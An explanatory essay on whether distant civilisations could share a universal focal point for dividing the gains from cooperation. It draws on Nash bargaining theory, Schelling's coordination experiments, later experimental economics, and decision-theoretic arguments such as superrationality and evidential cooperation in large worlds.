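# Galactic-scale cooperation and the idea of a universal focal point for fairness

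## What is a focal point for fairness, and why would distant agents need one?

A focal point for fairness is a division of the gains from cooperation that agents could all adopt without discussing it, because each expects the others to notice it. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It matters most for agents who would benefit from working together but cannot negotiate. Some writers on cooperation at very large scales suggest that a single division might serve everyone, because any careful reasoner would find it, whatever it wants and wherever it evolved. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, an informal post about negotiation between rational agents, Yudkowsky (2013) called such a standard the "Galactic Schelling Point".

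Suppose there are two civilisations, Alder and Birch. Alder wants forests to exist and does not mind where, while Birch wants telescopes. Alder lives among dry, metal-rich worlds, where telescopes are easy to build but forests would hardly grow. Birch has warm, wet worlds to spare. With little effort, each could make something the other values highly. They could divide the gains in many ways, but they have no way to discuss which to choose.

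Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 unit and gives the other side 3. With Alder's result first, the possibilities are:

| | Birch helps | Birch does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alder does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers measure utility, and an agent prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derives the scale from choices between gambles. If Birch is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a coin toss between a better and a worse one, the guaranteed outcome gets the number halfway between the other two. Utility therefore measures how much risk an agent would take to get one outcome rather than another, as well as how the agent ranks them.

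Whatever Birch does, Alder is 1 unit better off keeping its resources, and the same is true for Birch. If both keep their resources, both get 0. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Yet both would prefer the top left corner, where each gets 2. Game theorists call a game with this pattern a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose that Alder and Birch have found a reason to help each other. Each can still choose how much to help. If Alder devotes a fraction *a* of its spare capacity to telescopes and Birch devotes a fraction *b* to forests, Alder's utility is 3*b* − *a* and Birch's is 3*a* − *b*. If both help fully, each gets 2. If Alder helps fully and Birch helps at half capacity, Alder gets 0.5 and Birch gets 2.5; if they swap roles, the numbers swap too. All three outcomes are better for both sides than 0 and 0, and all three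 lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The part of the frontier where both sides benefit lies between two endpoints. At one, Alder helps fully and Birch helps at a third of its capacity, so Alder's utility is 0. At the other, the roles are reversed and Birch's utility is 0.

This is a bargaining problem. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, defines one by a feasible set *F*, which contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach together, and a disagreement point *d*, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. Here *d* is (0, 0). A bargaining solution is a rule that takes any pair (*F*, *d*) and returns one outcome in *F*. Alder and Birch need to use the same bargaining solution.

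### Why "split it equally" is not yet an answer

Splitting the gain equally, the natural suggestion, would require a common scale, and the numbers for Alder and Birch are on separate scales. A split of 2 and 2 therefore only looks equal. Nash notes that if a function *u* describes an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any constant *b* and any positive *a*, because every choice the agent would make, including every choice between gambles, stays the same. Setting the disagreement point at zero for both parties, as Nash does, removes *b* but leaves *a* arbitrary.

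If we multiply all of Birch's numbers by 5, nothing about Birch changes, but full help on both sides now gives Alder 2 and Birch 10. The point on the frontier with equal numbers is now 2.5 each, where Birch helps fully and Alder helps at half capacity. If we multiply Alder's numbers by 5 instead, the equal point is where Alder helps fully and Birch helps at half capacity.

This can leave both parties worse off. If Alder uses the units that favour Alder, Birch uses the units that favour Birch, and each in good faith does its share of what it considers an equal split, both help at half capacity and get 1, when both could have had 2. Treutlein proves a general version of this. Where each party's contribution adds to the total and the frontiers are smooth, parties who each maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities reach the Pareto frontier only if they all use the same weights, and so the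 same exchange rate between their utilities.

People often avoid this problem because they have money. Nash shows that if two bargainers share a medium of exchange, and each values it at a roughly constant rate over the amounts in question, his solution gives them equal money profits. In his barter example, which has no money, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This does not mean that Bill got the better deal, because Nash tells the reader to regard the two utility functions as arbitrary. Treutlein argues that splitting gains equally makes sense only where there is a common currency worth the same to both sides, and that cooperation between distant agents with arbitrary values offers none.

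There is evidence that people compare utilities anyway. In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's assumptions on thirty pairs of subjects, who respected symmetry but constantly violated the assumption that rescaling one side's utility should make no difference. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their gains with each other's whenever they can. Partly in response to these difficulties, Kalai (1977) shows in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* that bargainers who satisfy a different set of axioms must be making such comparisons. Economists still argue about how far any bargaining solution avoids comparing utilities, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* treats both that question and whether to allow comparisons at all as far from obvious. Even if comparison is legitimate, it is much easier for two humans, who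 can each imagine being in the other's place, than for a civilisation that wants forests and one that wants telescopes.

In the example above, probably nobody would choose anything but full help on both sides, because the example is symmetric. Some choice of units makes Alder's and Birch's positions mirror images, and Nash's symmetry assumption then requires equal numbers in those units. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) similarly observes that efficiency and symmetry are enough to yield a 50-50 split of a pie if the players have the same utility functions.

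If Birch's forests are worth 9 to Alder rather than 3, however, full help on both sides gives Alder 8 and Birch 2, and no choice of units makes the problem symmetric. A fair deal might have Birch cut its help to 40 per cent, so that each side gets 2.6, or it might have both help fully, since both then make the same effort. Full help is also an equal split, at 8 each, in units where Birch's numbers are four times as large. Real civilisations would presumably differ in resources, in values and in how easily they can do favours, so this asymmetric case is the one to worry about. Yudkowsky concedes in a clarification to his post that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly, so he assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asks how agents should behave once they have it.

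### Focal points

Ordinary equilibrium reasoning does not pick a division either. In the game that Rasmusen calls "Splitting a Pie", two players simultaneously name a share, and both get nothing if the shares exceed the whole when added together. If one player claims 70 per cent, the other does best to claim 30, and vice versa. So 70-30 is a Nash equilibrium, as are 50-50, 80-20 and a continuum of others.

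In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposes how people choose in such cases. In one of his examples, a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have no agreed meeting place. He cannot just predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls such a clue a focal point. It typically has to be both prominent and unique, so the lost-and-found desk is no use if the store has several. Focal points can also settle conflicts of interest. When Schelling asked people to divide $100 without talking, most claimed $50. But he did not think this made the outcome fair. In his view, even a 50-50 split is arbitrary, and it seems fair only because nobody has supplied any facts, such as need or prior ownership, that would count against it.

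Schelling also says that prominence depends on "time and place and who the people are". Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might head for its centre, but only someone who knows mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. A universal focal point would have to work without landmarks, shared customs or a shared past. Treutlein suggests that a bargaining solution might serve as one if it follows from a few simple axioms that agents anywhere could find plausible.

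### Three kinds of distance

Discussions of cooperation on a cosmic scale often run together agents who are in quite different positions.

Some agents can meet, make offers, refuse them, watch what the other side does and perhaps sign something binding. A focal point may still influence the outcome, because talks end only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. Schelling thinks that conspicuous options supply such points even when people can speak freely. Yudkowsky's agents belong in this group, despite the word "galactic", because they know each other's source code and can use it to reach something like a binding agreement.

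Others can exchange signals, but only slowly. If Alder and Birch live a thousand light years apart, Alder waits two thousand years for the answer to a question. It can eventually learn what Birch wants and reward or punish what Birch has done, but in the meantime it has to act on a guess. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, mentions space exploration under light-speed delays as one case where agents could avoid a great deal of communication by converging on the same answer without talking.

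Finally, some agents may never be able to affect each other, because no signal will ever pass between their parts of the universe. Alder cannot observe such a partner, pay it, threaten it or find out whether it kept its side of the bargain, so any reason to help must come from elsewhere. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent helps because its own choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. In acausal trade, agents rely on modelling each other's decisions. Treutlein sees no principled line between the two, and he admits that a bargaining model fits such agents imperfectly. They never negotiate, so negotiations cannot break down, and it is unclear what the disagreement point should be.

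These differences matter because an argument can work at one distance and fail at another. Fear of retaliation may lead neighbours to cooperate, and it might even work over a few thousand years between patient civilisations, but it gives nobody a reason to help a stranger who will never know whether they did. However, if simple axioms single out one division, they do so at any distance.

### The universal claim

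The proposal that a focal point for fairness could serve agents everywhere combines three claims:

1. Distant agents have reason to cooperate, even where nobody can enforce a deal.
2. One way of dividing the gains stands out from the rest.
3. The agents can all identify that division, and can expect one another to do so.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. Alder and Birch might have excellent reasons to cooperate but still face several equally justified divisions, such as equal effort and equal gain in the lopsided example. Or a single division might stand out to anyone who knew the whole bargaining problem, but Alder might not know that Birch wants telescopes, or how many resources forests require on Birch's worlds. Alder then couldn't tell what the gains are, so a rule for dividing them would be of little use to it.

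There is also some tension between the claims. Near-copies of Alder could easily guess what Alder considers fair. But they would want forests too, and in Treutlein's model, agents who are certain that everyone else shares their values and circumstances have nothing to trade. The gains come from trading with agents who want different things, and the more those agents also differ from Alder in other ways, the less shared background there is to make any one division stand out.

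## How well do focal points work when interests conflict?

The couple in Schelling's department store want only to find each other. Alder and Birch have a harder problem, because each would prefer the obvious division to favour it. Economists have run experiments on such cases since Schelling's own, nearly always with small sums of money and participants who share much of their culture.

### Schelling's games

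Schelling began with problems in which nobody had a reason to disagree. He asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win if they matched their partner. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. When he asked for any positive number, two fifths chose 1. When he asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. He suspected that his subjects favored the station because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

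He then made the prizes unequal. In the new heads-or-tails game, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 players in each role, 16 A's and 15 B's still chose heads, so most B's chose the outcome that paid them less. In a three-player game, the players were assigned the letters A, B and C, and each wrote all three letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Of the 16 players assigned C, 14 wrote ABC.

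Schelling argues that nobody can win these games by outwitting a partner. B may prefer tails, but choosing tails earns nothing unless A also chooses it, and B has no way to propose that. The disadvantaged player therefore often accepts the focal outcome "simply because he knows that the other will expect him to".

Ignorance can even be an advantage. In one version of a game about parachutists who must find each other on a map, A knew where B had landed, B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Most of the B's stayed where they were, and virtually all the A's walked the whole way. Similarly, when only one player could see the other's prizes, that player usually chose whatever the other liked best. By the same reasoning, if Alder knows what Birch wants, and knows that Birch cannot work out what Alder wants, Alder would concede.

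Schelling's sample, which he called unscientific, suggests that conflicting interests make coordination harder. Based on the votes above, two randomly chosen players would match about 75 per cent of the time with equal prizes and about 58 per cent of the time with unequal ones, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

### What happened in controlled tests

Games like the first version of heads or tails, where every way of matching pays everyone the same, are called pure coordination games. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reports experiments on them. A companion experiment, reported in *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta, 1994), used games whose equilibria differed only in their labels to test whether players draw on shared ideas of what stands out. Many replications followed, and a review, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni,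 Sugden and Zheng, 2020), concludes that people find focal points easily when their interests coincide.

Focal points work much less well when interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked each player in a pair to choose between two options labelled X and Y. The players got nothing unless they chose the same option. In some games, a match paid each player $5. In others, matching on X paid one player slightly more, and matching on Y paid the other slightly more.

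| Payoffs when the players match | Share choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make people coordinate less well than if they had tossed coins. When the larger payoff was $5.10, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, as if each side were trying to give way to the other. When it was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more, which also led to mismatches.

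Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tested whether people take more care over larger sums by tripling the payoffs. Players chose the salient label more often in pure coordination games, but not when their interests conflicted. Tripling a few dollars is weak evidence about stakes the size of a civilisation, but the result does not support the idea that higher stakes alone would make distant agents converge.

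Isoni, working with Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui, got better results in 2013 with a game that looked more like bargaining. Two players each had a "base" on opposite sides of a grid, with valuable discs between them. Each player privately marked the discs they wanted, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. When there were two discs of unequal value, the players could agree only if one left the better disc to the other. In some games each disc lay nearer to one base, which suggested that each player should take the closer one, while in others the positions suggested no such rule.

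When the discs were worth 6 and 5, about three quarters of the players claimed the closer disc. Pairs could expect to earn 64.8 per cent of the available money, compared with 48.6 per cent when the layout gave no clue. With discs worth 8 and 3, the figures were 51.4 and 45.7 per cent. With discs worth 10 and 1, they were 36.9 and 35.0 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the matching game without conflict, closeness raised expected earnings from 46.7 to 84.4 per cent. A focal point can therefore help people with opposed interests, but closeness helped less as the values of the discs became more unequal. Closeness may have worked better than the letter X because people associate it with ownership, and distant agents might not share that association.

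Unequal outcomes might make coordination harder because players dislike inequality or because they disagree about who should get the larger share. To separate these explanations, a later experiment by Isoni, Sugden and Jiwei Zheng compared ordinary conflict games with a "pizza night" game, in which the same player did better wherever the two met. Pairs agreed more often in the pizza night game than in the conflict games, even when the payoffs were 17 and 4, but less often than in pure coordination games. Isoni and colleagues infer that inequality makes coordination somewhat harder, but that conflict of interest has the larger effect.

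Hiding the payoffs did not help either. In a version of the disc game where players knew only their own values, and so could not tell whether their interests conflicted, they claimed the closer disc less often than players who knew they were in conflict. This is discouraging for agents who must guess at each other's values, and so for the plan of using one focal point for every stranger.

Conversation changes which clues matter. Schelling expected focal points to matter even in open talks, partly because talks with a deadline end in a moment when neither side can reply. When Isoni and his co-authors gave players 90 seconds to make and revise visible claims, the players rarely left any disc unclaimed. They preferred the least unequal division that wasted nothing, and closeness mattered mainly for deciding who got the larger share when an equal split was impossible. The experiment gives some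 reason to hope that a focal point can be found in the structure of the bargain itself, because these players put payoffs ahead of labels.

### When two fairness rules compete

A focal point based on payoffs still has to compete with other focal points. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf showed in 1979 how easily two focal points can lead to different divisions. Their players had a fixed time to agree on how to divide 100 points, and neither got anything if they failed. Each point gave a player a one per cent chance of winning a cash prize, and the two players' prizes could differ.

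Suppose the first player's prize is $20 and the second's is $5. Splitting the points equally gives each player the same chance of winning, but the first can expect $10 and the second $2.50. To equalise their expected winnings at $4 each, the first player must take 20 points and the second 80. The Nash bargaining solution splits the points equally whatever the prizes, because it doesn't depend on how one player's winnings compare with the other's.

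Players commonly split the points equally when they knew only their own prize, but often equalised the expected money when both knew both prizes. Roth and Keith Murnighan later varied who knew what, and found that the outcome depended on what the player with the smaller prize knew. Agreements tended towards equal money if that player knew both prizes, and towards equal points otherwise. Presumably a standard has little effect when the person it would help cannot tell that it applies.

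Ignorance might therefore remove some rival standards of fairness for agents who cannot compare their gains. But Roth's players could still count points, a unit that Alder and Birch lack.

Competing standards can also waste the gains from cooperation. In a card game that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden ran in 1992, a set of four aces was worth £10 and any smaller set was worth nothing. The experimenters dealt the aces between two players, who could pool them and then had to demand shares of the £10 without talking. If the demands came to more than £10, both players got nothing. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one player held one ace and the other held three, about half of each group demanded £5. But a third of those with one ace demanded £2.50, while 12 per cent of those with three demanded £7.50 and 24 per cent demanded £6.

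If we pair these players at random, about one pair in six gets nothing because the player with one ace demands an equal split and the other demands £6 or £7.50. In about another sixth of pairs, the player with one ace asks for £2.50 and the player with three asks for £5, leaving a quarter of the money unclaimed. Each of these demands follows a recognisable idea of fairness or a compromise between two of them.

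The wording of a problem can determine which division people choose. Schelling told two people that their incomes were $100 and $150 and that they had to cover a tax of $25 between them without discussing it. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. He points out that this problem is logically the same as dividing a sum of money, where people choose equal shares, because each person could pay $25 and the two could then divide a $25 refund. When he added details about family size and spending habits, the proportional rule lost its prominence, and most people in both roles split the tax equally. A bargaining solution would have to treat all these versions alike, because the possible outcomes are the same in each.

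### How far do people share an idea of fairness?

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who also cared only about money would offer as little as possible. According to Isoni and colleagues, offers in most experiments average between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, responders often reject offers below 20 per cent, and an equal split is often the most common offer.

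This has several possible explanations besides equality being a focal point. People may dislike unequal outcomes, want to punish unkindness, feel guilty about letting others down or follow a social norm of sharing. A being without these motives could understand the game perfectly and see nothing special about an equal split. Isoni and colleagues therefore put more weight on experiments with arbitrary labels, where a taste for equality cannot explain the result. However, conflicting interests also reduce coordination the most in those experiments.

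People from different places can also respond differently to the same clues. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave participants from the United States and India three options. Two options each favoured a different player, and the third paid both the same middling amount. Without a prompt, participants chose the equal option most often. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt that drew attention to one of the unequal options, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt that drew attention to the equal one. The study compared only two countries, but their participants reacted differently even though both groups understood the game.

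An experiment at the University of Michigan went further and tried to install fairness rules from scratch. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, had groups of twelve students bargain over lottery tickets towards a $10 prize. Two players made simultaneous claims, and each got what it claimed if the two claims were compatible. The possibilities were lopsided, so different rules gave different answers:

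| Rule | First role | Second role |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 |

Each student first played ten practice games against simulated opponents, whose claims gradually approached one of these four outcomes. The students then played forty games against real people, with changing partners and roles. The practice could start a group close to any of the four outcomes, although the one with the largest total was the hardest to establish.

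The groups that began at equal gains or at the largest total did not stay there. Binmore and colleagues had blurred the limit on what the two players could jointly claim, so a pair of claims slightly over it still had some chance of success. At equal gains, a player in the first role could therefore ask for more at little risk. Only a limited band of outcomes gave neither side a reason to change its claim, and by the end the typical player in every group was close to that band. The band included the Nash solution and outcomes very near the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

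However, the groups that had practised equal gains ended with median claims between 6.35 and 7.2 for the first role, while those that had practised the Nash solution ended between 8 and 8.55. When Binmore and colleagues then asked what would be fair, each group's median answer closely followed its final claims. The equal-gains groups put the fair amount for the first role between 5.55 and 7.1, and the Nash groups put it between 7.95 and 8.2. Students from the same university, playing the same game, came to different views of fairness after about half an hour of different experience. Individual answers were much more scattered, and recent play explained only about 14 per cent of the variation among them.

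Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that showing players the expected earnings from each possible claim on screen may have made maximising itself the focal point. When they removed that indicator for some groups that began at equal gains, the results were broadly similar. They conclude that social norms matter but seldom last if they require people to keep acting against their own advantage. That conclusion depends on repeated play. Neighbours who deal with each other many times might correct an unstable rule, but agents who can never observe each other would have no results to learn from, so each would be left with the rule it started with.

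### Why focal points work at all

Ordinary equilibrium reasoning can't explain why anyone should choose heads, just as it can't pick one division of a pie. In *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games*, Colman (1997) offers a psychological explanation for choosing the focal option and a justification that holds only under certain conditions. He is responding to arguments that the choice has no rational justification. The two leading theories have different implications for strangers.

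The first, which Crawford and his co-authors favour, is level-*k* reasoning. It starts with a naive player who acts on instinct, perhaps by picking the most noticeable option. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to that player, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. If the naive player picks heads, players at every level pick heads. In a conflict game, however, each player's instinct may be to choose its own favourite. A level-1 player expects this and gives way, while a level-2 player expects the other to give way and chooses its own favourite. Two players at the same level then always fail to coordinate, because either both insist or both yield.

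On this account, reasoning builds on the original instinct but doesn't supply it. Two civilisations could both reason well and still fail to coordinate if evolution had given them different first impulses, or even the same selfish one.

In team reasoning, which Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, each player asks what the two of them should do and then does its part, rather than asking what it should do given what the other will do. Players looking for a rule that serves them both will reject "take your own favourite", because that rule fails whenever both follow it. This approach seems more promising for distant agents because it requires no shared history. But each would have to think of the other as a member of its team, and team reasoning may still not settle the choice. In the $6 and $5 game, X and Y benefit the team equally, so the players need some further reason to prefer one.

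Isoni and colleagues report evidence that people use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the game. They also report disagreement about which is the default. With either kind, players have to describe their options before reasoning about them. On Schelling's maps, a player can think of a place as "the house" or as "a crossroads". One map had a single house and many crossroads. All eleven people who chose the house met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. Whether an option is unique, as Schelling required, therefore depends on how a player describes it, and the other player has to think of the same description.

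For Alder and Birch, "equal gains" is like the many crossroads, because it picks out a different outcome for every choice of units. A rule that gives the same answer in all units would be more like the house, but Alder can rely on it only if Birch's concepts also bring it to mind. Mathematics might provide shared descriptions, but two mathematicians can find different properties natural, and the experiments with money and points show how easily a second reasonable description can compete with the first.

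### Justice as a way of choosing between equilibria

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that ideas of justice can serve as a focal point even among people who do not care about justice. Suppose a valuable object lies near two people, and each must decide whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that person gets 99 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If neither claims it, both get 0.

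The game has an equilibrium in which the first person claims the object and the second defers, and another in which the roles are reversed. In a third, each claims it with a probability of 99 per cent, and they fight so often that both gain nothing on average. Myerson interprets the first two equilibria as ownership and the third as a society without settled property rights. If both people share an idea of justice under which the object is due to the first, the second does best to defer even if neither cares about justice, because claiming the object would only start a fight.

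Myerson's argument gives selfish agents a reason to respect a shared standard, but it would support almost any standard. In Swedish experiments by Håkan Holm, both men and women played more aggressively when they knew their partner was a woman. In mixed pairs, this helped them coordinate, to the woman's disadvantage. That is hard to see as fair, although it selects an equilibrium just as Myerson describes. A universal focal point could likewise be useful without being just.

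Even when a better standard exists, people may be unable to adopt it alone. Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs and can be friendly or aggressive. Each person gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, but someone who is friendly to an aggressive partner gets 0. Islanders who expect aggression therefore do best to be aggressive, even if they know that people on the other island live better. Myerson thinks only someone they accept as a leader could change their expectations, and scattered civilisations have no such leader.

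The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a natural rule that would select a single equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, without relying on labels, customs or surroundings. Agents with no common culture would need such a rule. Schelling replied, as Myerson recounts, that any theorist can regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing in an imagined world where everyone accepts it. Two rules could both pass that test and still recommend different outcomes, so Alder would need another reason to expect that Birch had chosen the same rule.

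## Why cooperate with agents you can never meet?

A focal point is useful to Alder and Birch only if they have some reason to keep a bargain. If no signal will ever pass between them, rewards and threats cannot give them that reason, but Alder's choice might still be evidence about Birch's. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives Alder a reason to help, and they usually approach the question through simpler cases.

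### Two copies of one program

Suppose someone puts two copies of a program in separate rooms and has them play Alder and Birch's game. As before, each gets 2 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, it loses 1 and the other gets 3. Each tries only to raise its own score. The program uses no randomness and both copies have the same input, so they will make the same choice, and both know this.

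Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* describes causal decision theory (CDT) as the view that agents should do whatever would be most likely to lead to good outcomes if they did it. Nothing in one room affects the other, so refusing is 1 unit better whatever the other copy does. A program that follows CDT therefore refuses, and both copies get 0.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) judges each choice by how well it should expect to do given that it makes that choice. A copy that helps can be sure that the other is helping too, so it expects 2, while a copy that refuses can be equally sure of getting 0, so each copy helps. The copies do not have to match perfectly. If their choices agree with probability *p*, whichever choice a copy makes, then helping is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average and refusing is worth 3(1 − *p*), so helping is better whenever *p*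 is above two thirds. At 90 per cent, helping is worth 1.7 and refusing 0.3.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an FDT agent picks the output that has the best effects across every instance of its procedure. Here the same procedure runs in both rooms, so each copy gets 2 if the program helps and 0 if it doesn't. The program therefore helps.

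EDT and FDT agree about exact copies, but for different reasons. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about its copy's separate choice in the other room, while an FDT agent regards both choices as a single output. This difference matters when the players are only similar.

### Superrationality

The argument for helping a copy has a broader form, which Hofstadter (1985) calls superrationality. He introduced the term in June 1983, in a column titled *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a simplified version of the game that Hofstadter played with friends and colleagues. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply C or D without conferring. Anyone who replies C gives each of the other nineteen people $2, and anyone who replies D gets $5. Each person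 therefore gets $38 if everyone replies C, but only $5 if everyone replies D. Yet anyone can gain $5 by switching from C to D, whatever the others do.

The letter adds that the recipients were chosen for their skill at reasoning about strange problems like this one. Hofstadter argues that they should send C. He compares the problem to dividing 507 by 13, where schoolchildren work out the answer rather than choosing it. If there is a rational reply, each recipient who finds it can infer that the others will find it too. They then only have to compare everyone sending C with everyone sending D.

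Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on similarity, because in most situations nobody can be sure that everyone is rational. If the players think about such problems in similar ways, each player's decision is evidence about what the others will decide, though usually weaker evidence than Hofstadter's argument assumes.

A player who reasons like the others can't exploit this by making an exception for himself. Oesterheld imagines a participant named Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. But the others have no reason to care about Dennis. If his reasoning resembles theirs, making an exception for himself is evidence that someone called Dana is making an exception for Dana. Similarly, Alder can't make forests the universal standard by deciding that everyone should want them. At most, it can infer that Birch is making the same kind of case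 for telescopes.

Learning too much about what others will do can remove the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will send D. The participant's own reply is now almost no evidence of what the others will send, so sending D looks better. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, everyone sends D and they all do worse than if they had heard nothing. Each person would have a reason to defect even if they learned that everyone else had cooperated.

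One response, known as updatelessness, is to follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to before you heard the news. A participant who had committed to sending C whatever the news would have had reason to expect better news. The example also helps explain why Oesterheld applies superrationality to the universe at large even though he thinks it has few implications for dealings on Earth. People usually have plenty of direct evidence about what their neighbours will do, whereas Alder's own reasoning may be almost the only evidence it has about an unreachable civilisation.

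### The argument for a very large universe

Oesterheld assumes that the universe, or a collection of universes, contains a vast number of agents whom we can neither observe nor affect. A universe that extends far enough in space would meet this condition. The universe might be infinite, which creates difficulties because adding a forest to infinitely many forests may not increase the total. Treutlein's model avoids these difficulties by assuming a finite number of agents, although he considers an infinite universe the most likely setting for this kind of cooperation.

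He then supposes that some of these agents make decisions much as we do. They don't have to be common. Suppose 99.99 per cent of agents have never thought about superrationality and make choices unrelated to ours. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

The agents must also care about what happens outside their own regions, and they must want different things. Birch can do nothing for Alder if Alder values only the forests it can visit. If Birch wants forests as much as Alder does, it will probably plant them anyway.

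Finally, agents must be able to help one another while giving up little of what they themselves value. Oesterheld imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. With the same effort, this person can produce either 1 more unit of what they value or 100 units for agents elsewhere who care about art, science or happy lives. In another universe, someone who cares about art lives among plenty of it and a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, the first person's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too.

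Oesterheld concludes from these premises that we have reason to promote the values of similar agents elsewhere. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). He uses an idealised case to show how strong the effect could be. Suppose *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units for its own values or *c* units for each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. If all of them help, each helper has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any particular agent, so an agent can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc* units. It should therefore help whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. If each agent helps just one other, it should help whenever *c* is greater than *b*, so its own values get no special priority. For example, it should produce 100 units for another agent's values rather than 1 for its own.

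Oesterheld acknowledges that perfect correlation and identical circumstances are unrealistic, but the calculation still shows how ECL differs from ordinary exchange. You can have reason to help agents who cannot help you, as long as your decision is evidence that others who can help you will. Agents who were never going to cooperate do not affect the comparison between helping and refusing, even if they receive some of the benefits.

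### Can a correlation be a reason to act?

Causal decision theorists see no reason for Alder to give up forests, because Alder's decision does not cause Birch to do anything. This is a common view among philosophers. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a small sum. CDT favours taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Oesterheld cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers endorsed taking both boxes and about 20 per cent endorsed taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to endorse taking both.

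Critics have good examples, including one that Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky. In it, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A gene turns out to cause both the abscesses and a taste for gum, while gum itself is mildly protective. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing is bad news because it suggests that you have the gene, but avoiding gum would only make things worse. If avoiding gum is a mistake, critics can say that Alder makes the same mistake by helping Birch in order to receive good news.

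Oesterheld replies that a gene influencing a decision is different from two similar procedures reaching the same conclusion. Several decision theories allow an agent to chew the gum and still cooperate with its copy. He also doubts that EDT forbids chewing. The people in the study followed a craving, while someone who has read the study and decides by argument has reasons that have little to do with the gene. Similarly, wet grass is poor evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on.

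A causal decision theorist can also accept part of the conclusion. Suppose you learn today that someone will copy you tonight and make the copies play the donation game tomorrow. If you commit now to cooperating, your commitment will cause every copy to cooperate, so CDT favours making it. But Alder cannot cause Birch to cooperate this way, because Birch already exists and is not a copy of anything Alder can change.

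Treutlein attributes another argument, based on uncertainty, to William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and colleagues. If evidential decision theory (EDT) is correct, Alder's decision matters as evidence of what a huge number of agents do, so much more is at stake than if causal decision theory (CDT) is correct. Even someone who finds EDT fairly unlikely might therefore have reason to act on it. This argument requires that the stakes can be compared across theories of rational choice. Someone nearly certain of CDT could also reasonably object that a tiny doubt should not control their behaviour.

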